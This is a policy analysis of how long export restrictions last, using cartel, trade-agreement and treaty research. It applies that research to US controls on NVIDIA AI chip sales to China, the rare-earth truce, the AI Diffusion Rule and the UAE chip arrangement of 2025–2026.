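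Cartels also favor clear divisions of the market, and four-fifths of those in Levenstein and Suslow's sample assigned territories or customers to each member. National borders work well as dividing lines because any sale across one is evidence of cheating. Yet cartels with such divisions did not collapse from within significantly less often than the others. The comparison is rough because nearly all cartels that could divide a market did so, and the rest may have been in unusual markets.

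### Escape clauses

Most trade agreements let a member suspend its promises for a while without leaving. Rosendorff and Milner use a model to explain why, and why suspending them should carry a penalty. In the model, two governments have promised to keep trade barriers low, and in each period companies at home press them to raise barriers. Neither government can foresee how strong the pressure will be. If the pact allows no exceptions, the threshold for the discount factor is the same as in the two-supplier example, except that it must be calculated with the largest temptation that could ever arise.

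Suppose the gain from breaking the restraint is usually 6 but reaches 25 in a very bad year. The discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.75 to 0.93 in that year. Two governments with a discount factor of 0.9 would cooperate for years, then stop permanently the first time the gain reached 25.

An escape clause lets a government break its promise for one period, accept a penalty and return without retaliation from its partners. In the example, continued cooperation is worth about 18 more than collapse. If the penalty were less than 6, governments would escape every year and the promise would mean nothing. If it were much more than 18, a government in trouble would prefer to leave for good. A penalty of 12 would keep both governments in the agreement, and they would escape only in the bad years.

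Trade history fits the idea that governments leave commitments by the route with the smallest penalty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), had a formal escape clause, but governments that used it had to compensate the exporters they hurt or accept retaliation. They used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Antidumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that a foreign company sells below "fair value", required no compensation, and governments invoked them more than 2,000 times after 1970. When negotiators created the WTO, they tried to draw governments back to the formal clause by removing the right to retaliate for the first three years a government used it. The legal scholars Schwartz and Sykes similarly argue that the WTO's system of authorized sanctions was meant to lower the penalty for breaking a promise, because retaliation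 under the old system had become excessive.

It is harder to test whether flexible agreements get better results, because a government that plans to open its markets may adopt an antidumping law for that very reason. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, dealt with this by modeling the two decisions together. After that correction, countries with an antidumping system were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. This is good evidence that having an exit makes governments willing to promise more, but the study didn't measure how long they keep their promises.

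An escape clause can also invite the political pressure it is supposed to relieve. In most of these models, pressure on governments arises independently of the agreement. In *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions*, lobbies instead choose how hard to push, and the traditional escape clause no longer helps governments through political shocks. Only the government concerned knows how much pressure it is under, a problem that Bagwell and Staiger (2004) examine in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*. Its partners can't check whether an emergency is genuine, which is another reason to require something in return for using the clause.

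Both problems would be serious for chips. A tariff increase benefits a whole industry, but one company makes most of the chips that China wants to buy, so it would get most of the benefit from lobbying for an exception. The price of relaxing a restriction may also fall on the wrong party. In the model, the government that relaxes its promise pays, but the United States earned money from the duty on H200 chips when it relaxed its restriction on them. No other supplier country received anything.

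Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties seldom contain escape clauses, although some allow a country to withdraw after giving notice. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden demands from interest groups over missiles than over imports. AI chip restrictions have a weapons-related purpose, but their politics are closer to those of trade, which would point toward including an escape clause. But chips exported during a year's suspension can't be taken back, whereas a government can lower a tariff it raised for a year, so the clause would need a limit on quantity as well as a penalty for using it.

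Davis and Pelc argue in *Cooperation in Hard Times* that governments protect their industries less in a crisis that many countries share than in one they face alone, partly because of the lesson of the Smoot-Hawley tariffs of 1930. If governments resist pressure from exporters in the same way, a slump that hits every chipmaker would threaten joint restrictions less than one that leaves a single supplier with unsold stock.

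### Agreements that expire

Governments can also cope with uncertainty by making shorter commitments. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, derived and tested the prediction that governments choose a fixed term more often when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less often when a fixed term is burdensome. She argues that an expiry date can make a promise more reliable, because a government that knows it can renegotiate soon has less reason to break it in the meantime.

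Her main example is coffee. In 1962, exporting countries agreed on quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted theirs to grow. The countries could not have agreed on a permanent division, so they settled for a limited term and revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. The cooperation lasted about a quarter of a century through this series of short agreements.

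Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tracked 7,966 international agreements that the United States reported between 1982 and 2012, with the survival statistics that medical researchers apply to patients. Treaties that the Senate had approved by a two-thirds vote lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, which presidents can make without that vote. Nyarko attributed the difference to the political effort of getting a treaty approved, which only a seriously committed president would make.

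Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected to counting agreements as dying when they had ended on schedule. She used 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations treaty collection, 76 of which include the United States as a member. One set of coders judged how uncertain the circumstances were and another recorded the terms, so that neither judgment would influence the other. Executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain circumstances and to have an end date. The choice of a treaty may therefore reflect the subject more than the president's commitment. A critical paper, *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements*, adds that existing agreements and institutions also influence how long governments make a new agreement last.

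If Nyarko is right, the US chip rules should be short-lived, because BIS can change them without a vote or even a comment period. Koremenos would consider whether officials kept refusing sales from one version of the rules to the next, rather than how long each version lasted. By that test, a series of short-lived rules could be more durable than a permanent ban that nobody enforces.

Importing countries helped police the quotas in the coffee agreements, including the United States, which wanted stable economies in Latin America during the Cold War. Chinese importers have no similar reason to help enforce American chip restrictions. Renewing the coffee agreements also required the consent of the countries whose shares changed, whereas BIS extends or drops its chip rules alone.

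*Contracting on Time* (2005) analyzes a buyer and a seller who must invest before they trade. In its model, a fixed-term contract that they constantly renegotiate can give them the right incentives to invest, and so can a perpetual contract that each can end with advance notice. Someone building a data center around imported chips would face a similar choice, but BIS can revoke current US licenses without notice, so they guarantee neither a fixed term nor a notice period.

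### What broke up cartels

Many cartels survive, though economists once commonly assumed that they soon fall apart because each member wants to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) surveyed earlier research in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and concluded that theory alone can't settle whether the temptation to cheat outweighs the profits from sticking together. Their 2010 study examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 29. The authorities rarely catch cartels that fail within months, so the true average is probably lower.

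About four-fifths of the cartels ended when antitrust authorities stepped in, some of them because a member had confessed in exchange for amnesty. Levenstein and Suslow estimated the chance that a cartel would break up in a given year. They separated the causes by treating prosecution as one risk and "natural death" as a competing one, which included cheating, the growth of outside producers and amnesty applications. The table gives the results for natural death. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that a cartel with a given feature was half as likely to break up this way in any year as one without it.

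| Feature of the cartel | Hazard ratio | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 0.14 | Yes |
| Active trade association | 0.22 | Yes |
| Punished members for cheating | 4.11 | Yes |
| A member unable to cover its interest payments | 3.41 | Yes |
| Each additional member | 0.94 | No |
| Assigned territories or customers | 0.59 | No |

Under a compensation scheme, a member that sold more than its quota bought goods from members that had sold less. This removed most of the gain from overselling without anyone having to decide who was to blame. Trade associations helped members exchange figures and settle disputes. Members that were nearly bankrupt couldn't wait for future profits, an effect represented by the discount factor in the first calculation.

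The result for punishment may not contradict that calculation, which depends on the threat of punishment. A threat can work without anyone carrying it out, and only 19 percent of the cartels did. Those that did were often fighting over what the terms should be, so punishment may have been a result of trouble and not its cause. The compensation result is also uncertain, because members that trusted each other enough to set up such a scheme might have stayed together without it. All these estimates rest on only 32 natural deaths, 17 of them amnesty applications.

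The number of members made no significant difference to how long cartels lasted, and Levenstein and Suslow report that every earlier comparison of cartels had found the same. This is some evidence against the common view that chip restrictions are easy to maintain because so few countries can make advanced chips. But most cartels in the sample were in very concentrated industries, where the four largest companies held on average 75 percent of the market, so the study can't show what would happen if advanced chipmaking spread to a dozen countries.

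Later studies gave less consistent results on patience. In the 2010 study, market interest rates had no significant effect on breakups. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that they broke up more often when real interest rates were high. A stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect. For governments, the nearest equivalent to a high interest rate is probably an approaching election or a budget crisis, but neither study provides evidence on that.

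Governments that restrict exports together have some advantages over a cartel. They can meet openly, write down what they have agreed and prosecute companies that break the rules, while cartel members have to hide from the law. But cartel members profit from holding back, because lower output raises prices. Companies under an export restriction lose sales and get little in return, so they have reason to push for its collapse. Governments could compensate the suppliers that give up the most, as a cartel's compensation scheme does, but they would have to find the money themselves, since an export restriction doesn't produce the extra profits that cartels use for this.

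## What happened to the ban on advanced AI chips for China

The United States has restricted AI chip exports to China since autumn 2022 and has changed the terms several times. The table shows the strongest NVIDIA data-center chip that a Chinese company could lawfully buy in each period, with or without a license.

| Period | What the US government did | Strongest lawful chip | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
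| Until September 2022 | No restriction | A100 | 4,992 |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | Barred fast chips with a fast interconnect | A800, then H800 | 4,992, then 15,832 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Stopped relying on interconnect speed | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | None of this type | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed the H20 again | H20 | 2,368 |
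| From January 2026 | Moved the H200 to case-by-case review | H200 | 15,832 |

In total processing performance (TPP), the January 2026 rule put Chinese buyers back where they had been in October 2023, when they could still order the H800. American companies had since moved on to newer chips. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) notes that the H200 is now two generations behind NVIDIA's latest chips.

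### From the first ban to the H20

The US government barred exports of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, a month before it published its general rule, and barred the A800 and H800 in October 2023. Small purchases continued. *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies bought A100s. *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* (The Straits Times, 2024) reports that after the 2023 ban, ten Chinese institutions obtained servers with restricted chips in a little over three months. NVIDIA said the tenders were for products already on sale before the restrictions.

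The batches were tiny, such as the six A100s bought by the Harbin Institute of Technology, which was under separate US export restrictions. Six is far too few to train a leading model. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Reuters that nobody could expect to stop all smuggling of such small chips. He thought the controls were meant to keep China from assembling large clusters.

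NVIDIA designed the H20 to fit under the Biden administration's October 2023 limits, and Chinese companies bought it lawfully until April 2025. The Trump administration then told NVIDIA that it needed a license because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Some press accounts wrongly attribute the license requirement to the Biden administration.

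The ban was imposed for the indefinite future but lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration let NVIDIA and AMD resume sales to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, objected in a letter described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He argued that the H20 should be judged against the chips Chinese companies could make in volume, which were far worse, rather than against the best American chips. He wanted a limit that allowed exports only slightly better than those Chinese chips and that changed as China's production did.

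In August the government arranged to take a share of the companies' revenue from these sales. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports that former officials doubted this was legal, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for a license application. The administration later collected 25 percent of H200 sales as an import duty, which appears to avoid that problem.

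Chinese authorities told companies in August 2025 to stop placing new orders for NVIDIA's AI chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* (2025). This was within about a month of the US government dropping its refusal to allow H20 sales. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, H20 sales were about $50 million out of total revenue of $57 billion, NVIDIA said on its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), so there was little H20 revenue to share.

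### The H200 licenses

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, and Moolenaar (2025) warned that China might get millions of chips that are generations ahead of its own. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was less critical at first. At a January hearing, he responded to Democrats by citing the new rule's safeguards and said it ruled out approvals for military end users, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

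Ten months later Mast published the results. The law lets his committee release confidential license applications if it finds that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. He used that power on November 19, 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

NVIDIA and AMD had applied to send 3,444,160 chips to Chinese companies. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent, across 21 applications, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). All the approved chips were NVIDIA H200s or AMD MI325Xs. The details in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* show how unevenly BIS treated the buyers.

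| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | 8% |
| All others | About 2.3 million | 607,868 | 26% |

HeadTopics, a news aggregator, also reports that BIS refused ByteDance and Alibaba more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad, so location probably explains much of why BIS approved one batch for Alibaba and refused another. If the 1.1 million chips are part of the 3.4 million total, BIS approved about 38 percent of the rest. That is the best available estimate of how officials used their discretion under the new standard, though it counts undecided applications as refusals.

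### What reached Chinese buyers

An approval doesn't mean that the chips were shipped. In May, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200 but that none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that NVIDIA planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February 2026 if the Chinese government agreed. Chinese officials worried that imports would slow the country's own chip industry, and considered requiring H200 buyers to also buy a set proportion of Chinese chips. In July they reportedly told large companies that they could have limited quantities of H200s for training AI models,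 perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favor Chinese processors for running them. China had in effect set up its own case-by-case review, so H200 sales needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments.

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

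NVIDIA's accounts allow a rough check on these figures. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At the price of about $27,000 per H200 that Reuters had reported, that equals about 89,000 chips. The number of H200s may be lower, since Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion also covers other Hopper products. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. Either NVIDIA had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

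On November 17, Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but she gave no reason. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before that. Stopping cost NVIDIA little, because these sales were only about 2 percent of its data-center revenue and it had more orders for its newest chips than it could fill.

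Chinese companies could also buy a weaker NVIDIA graphics card that complied with the export rules. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

### How long the ban lasted

The three measures give very different answers for each chip.

| Chip | Written term | Refusals in practice | Buyers without the chip |
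|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | License requirement from April 2025, with no end date | About three months | About three months under US rules, then mostly by Beijing's choice |
| H200 | Presumption of denial from October 2023 to January 2026, or 27 months | Ended between January and May 2026 | Most buyers still lacked it in November 2026 |
| Blackwell | Presumption of denial since October 2023 | Continuing | Continuing, apart from smuggling and rental abroad |

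The written ban on the H200 ended first, and officials then stopped refusing exports, but most buyers in China still didn't have the chips. A leaky ban would normally fail in a different order, with buyers finding the goods elsewhere while the rule is still in force. The H200 became scarcer in China after the United States relaxed its ban, as prices in the unofficial market indicate. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times its price a year earlier.

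The small number of H200s that reached China is weak evidence that the US restriction held. The United States had approved hundreds of thousands, and the chips in Hong Kong could have crossed the border within days if Beijing had allowed large imports.

The restriction on NVIDIA's newer chips has held up better. NVIDIA asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, and the administration didn't approve the request. But Trump suggested in November 2026 that sales might begin in two or three years, once Blackwell was no longer the most advanced generation, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If that happens, the newest chips will stay banned, but each chip will be banned for only a few years. That would count as durable if the aim is to keep China behind the United States, but not if the aim is to keep it below a fixed level of computing power.

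### Two readings of the licenses

Critics say the Commerce Department licensed chips to companies that help China's military. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether anyone had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India (2026).

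The dates weaken this charge, because only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in June 2026. But it had included them in a February version of the list, which it then withdrew, so Commerce officials had some warning. The list mainly restricts what the Pentagon can buy. The Commerce Department uses a separate list, the Entity List, to impose special export restrictions on companies. Being on the Pentagon's list also doesn't prove that a company will use chips for military work.

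The applications raise a more serious doubt. Many of NVIDIA's requests named two little-known companies, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, as possible installers of the chips. Dhar recounts in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that New York Times reporters visited their offices and found them empty. Mast called both "fake companies", though he spoke only conditionally about whether BIS had approved sales through them. Every application stated that the risk of diversion was low, and the review depended on those statements. If either firm was a front, at least one of the statements was wrong.

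NVIDIA says the process took more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The Commerce Department says the January rule added significant security requirements and that several agencies take part in each decision.

The claim about volume is true only by some comparisons. BIS approved about a quarter of what the companies wanted. In a July 2025 letter, Moolenaar put American companies' planned purchases for that year at more than 14 million AI processors, so the 879,868 that BIS approved would be about 6 percent of that total. But he expected Huawei's manufacturer to make only 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2025, less than a quarter of the number BIS approved. The approved chips have a combined TPP of at least 13.9 billion, nearly 18 times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years. Only a small number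 of chips were delivered, mainly because of Beijing.

Tim Teter, NVIDIA's top lawyer, told congressional investigators on December 2, 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with NVIDIA early in the year, according to the House committee's summary. He said NVIDIA then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments, and he passed their views to US agencies on a call that Kessler had asked him to join. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether Commerce adopted any of their edits. Regulators often consult the companies that will have to follow a rule, and a condition that buyers can't meet is useless. But BIS took no public comments before the January rule took effect, so Chinese buyers had a chance to comment that American critics of the policy did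 not.

The conditions also couldn't control resale within China. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, a military research center on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s from a Chinese reseller, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The university paid 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), more than twice the reported price for licensed buyers. The purchase record doesn't show whether the reseller got the chips from a licensed shipment or from smugglers.

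The records give good reason to doubt the quality of the review. So far, there is no evidence for the broader criticism usually made, that the licenses armed China's military on a large scale. The public could not assess either claim until six months after the approvals, because only Congress could release the data.

### A truce over export controls

While loosening its chip controls, the United States made a direct trade with China over other restrictions. On September 29, 2025, BIS issued its affiliates rule, which covered foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by blacklisted ones. Separate stakes counted together, so a company owned 30 percent by one blacklisted firm and 20 percent by another was covered. Ten days later, China restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and of rare-earth magnets. China refines 91 percent of the world's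 rare earths and makes 94 percent of the magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and each agreed to suspend his country's new restriction. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes the agreement as a straight exchange. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that China also promised general licenses, which cover many shipments at once, for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

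Each side agreed not to use export controls against the other, so the deal increased trade. It fits the economists' model of repeated cooperation better than chip restrictions do. If one side breaks the truce, the other can cut off supplies at once and restore them later, with losses only during the interruption, whereas a sale of chips made to punish a rival supplier can't be undone.

BIS also made the affiliates rule return automatically, using the same notice to remove the rule's text on November 10, 2025, and to schedule its return a year later (Federal Register, 2025). Because BIS had to publish another notice to keep the rule suspended, Beijing had a reason to keep its side of the bargain. BIS expected the suspension to reduce license applications by only 245 over the year, although many exporters would probably have dropped a sale before applying.

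In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, and in early November BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to match. The rule is now due to return on January 10, 2027, when China's suspension of its rare-earth controls also ends. BIS has not said whether it would change the rule first, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

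The truce soon came under strain when BIS announced its rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies on November 16 and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But on November 24 the ministry extended another part of the truce, the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension would have lapsed three days later. Both governments have so far treated the truce as separate from the dispute over AI chips.

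Rare-earth shipments have recovered less fully than the written terms suggest. After the September summit, the White House said the two sides were still working to bring rare-earth supplies back to "appropriate levels", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. As with the H200, the goods were slow to arrive even though a government had formally lifted a restriction.

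The Congressional Research Service reports that some former US officials object to any bargaining over security controls, saying the United States has previously rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate over them. The affiliates rule partly supports their objection, because China's retaliation led the United States to shelve the rule within weeks, and Beijing may expect the same tactic to work again. But American manufacturers needed the minerals, and without the rule Washington would have had less to offer in exchange.

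Political changes in the United States may end the arrangement. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects the two countries to return to tit-for-tat measures once the new members take office in January. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, about four weeks before the suspensions of the affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls run out.

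## Agreements with the Gulf states and other partner countries

Most countries that want advanced American chips are on good terms with the US government, which is willing to sell to them but wants a say in how many chips they get, who runs the data centers, and whether any of the hardware ends up in China. The Biden administration tried to set these terms worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration dropped the rule and negotiates with governments one at a time. Its negotiations have gone furthest with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

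### One scheme for the whole world

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, could buy unlimited chips. BIS kept its presumption of denial for arms-embargoed countries, including China. More than 100 other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel and some members of the European Union, were in a middle group, with a cap on the chips each country could buy.

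Buyers in the middle group had several ways to get chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated the limits as numbers of advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip NVIDIA sells for AI).

| Route | Limit | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | About 1,700 GPUs, outside the country's cap | No license |
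| Ordinary license | 50,000 GPUs per country | An application for each export |
| Government arrangement | 100,000 GPUs per country | The buyer's government aligns its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with the United States |
| National validated operator | 320,000 GPUs over two years | A company from outside the arms-embargoed countries meets US security standards |
| Universal validated operator | 7 percent of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one country | A company from the United States or a close ally meets the same standards |

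A validated operator is a data-center company that accepts American security standards and that BIS has approved in advance. Under the rule, a validated national operator could build only in specified locations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It could buy more than six times its country's basic cap, while a government that signed an arrangement with Washington, giving assurances, only doubled the cap.

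The Biden administration wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology while the training of the strongest models stayed in the United States and allied countries. It also expected its export rule to hinder smuggling. The White House argued that the burden would be light, since the great majority of orders were small enough to need no license. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed keeping caps only on countries that could overtake the United States in AI, naming the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and making small purchases easy for everyone else.

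Trump's Commerce Department called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule was indeed complex, covering who could import chips, how many, where they could go and how owners had to guard them. Earlier controls had drawn what CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls a "simple line" around China and a few other countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI. NVIDIA and AMD argued that it would push buyers toward China, and the European Commission objected to "second-tier status" for dozens of countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) also predicted that the two-tier order would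 backfire.

The warning that buyers would switch to Chinese chips was weak in the short run, since Moolenaar's low estimate of Huawei's 2025 output suggests they would have found few to buy. It was more convincing for the next decade, when Chinese factories may have plenty to sell. The European complaint was stronger, because the rule put EU members in different groups even though they share a single market.

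On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. In May 2026, after a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have sent to Congress before acting on it. The Diffusion Rule was therefore still the law, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Companies that had relied on the announcement and ignored the rule faced some risk, because the government has five years to bring a case.

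BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. It kept some parts, including a license exception for companies that develop and manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The bargain with the United Arab Emirates

Trump was in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule. During the visit, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership. The UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was getting at home. It also agreed to bring its security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. Press reports put the planned supply at up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a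 year, a fifth of them for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate. One year's supply at that rate would have been ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year cap, although the rule would have given American operators in the country a separate allowance.

The licenses came more slowly and covered fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a product in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of G42's annual share under the reported plan.

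BIS then changed the UAE's status in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, without public comment. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, which help decide who needs a license and which license exceptions a buyer can use. The rule removed the UAE from two groups that BIS uses for concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and put it in Country Group A:5, which gets the most generous exceptions.

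That step alone would have ended the UAE's license requirement for advanced chips, because BIS was enforcing the requirement only against countries in certain less favored groups and against Chinese and other restricted companies. BIS instead kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted buyers on a list.

| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license |
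| Eight listed American companies and their subsidiaries | No license |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No license until April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License, with a promise of favorable review |
| Any other company | License, with a presumption of approval, or an application to join the list |

The American companies on the list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are listed, so G42 can't use its status to bring in chips for an unlisted end user. State-owned corporations don't share the government's exemption. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that BIS has to approve the recipient by name first, correcting some newspaper reports that the rule had made controlled goods license-free for the whole country.

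Officials still make case-by-case decisions under this system, but they now review each buyer once instead of reviewing every order. A company applies to BIS to join the list, and BIS reviews its compliance record and consults the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS aims to review each request within 30 days, according to Mondaq. In its explanation of the rule, BIS mentions no cap on how many chips a listed company can then buy, although CNAS had singled out the UAE a year earlier as a country that needed one. BIS expected the rule to save only about 50 license applications a year, but it did not estimate how many chips those would cover, and a single application can cover tens of thousands.

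G42 and Core42 got their status for 270 days. To keep it after April 6, 2027, they must either become US companies or apply like anyone else. The explanation doesn't define what becoming a US company involves. A new headquarters address would be easy to arrange and change little about who controls them, while a sale to American owners would be a much larger concession.

For its first four months, the most valuable part of the bargain had an unusual legal basis. Mondaq notes that the July rule amended the regulations to exempt the listed buyers only for the less powerful category of controlled chips. For the top category, BIS only said in the rule's explanation that it would not enforce the license requirement against them. BIS had used the same approach to shelve the Diffusion Rule, and GAO had objected to that approach two months before the July rule.

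The November 2026 rule wrote a UAE license requirement into the regulations, with an exemption for the listed buyers. Holland & Knight calls this requirement new, while The Legal 500 describes the rule as preserving the July terms. They differ because BIS had been enforcing the UAE requirement through the Diffusion Rule's worldwide one, and when it deleted the worldwide requirement, it needed a separate clause to keep the UAE's in place. Little changed for Emirati buyers except that they could now cite a regulation. The listed buyers must obey the new limits on selling computing power to Chinese companies, since approval doesn't exempt them from controls on how anyone uses the chips.

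### Diversion and conflicts of interest

Earlier administrations resisted Abu Dhabi's lobbying for years because they feared that the technology would leak to China, according to Semafor. BIS says that the UAE now runs its own strategic trade controls and that an American export control officer works with the authorities there. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited "reported concerns" about diversion when the July rule came out, but her statement didn't identify a particular shipment. Diversion is plausible even without a known case because the UAE is a logistics hub with heavy transit trade. The list reduces this risk by limiting who may receive chips without a license, but it also removes the individual applications through which officials would have learned about each order.

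Warren also called the rule "corrupt". She said that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with that deal. MGX had used a digital token issued by World Liberty for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, adds that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced it. The Commerce Department attributed the change to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war against Iran.

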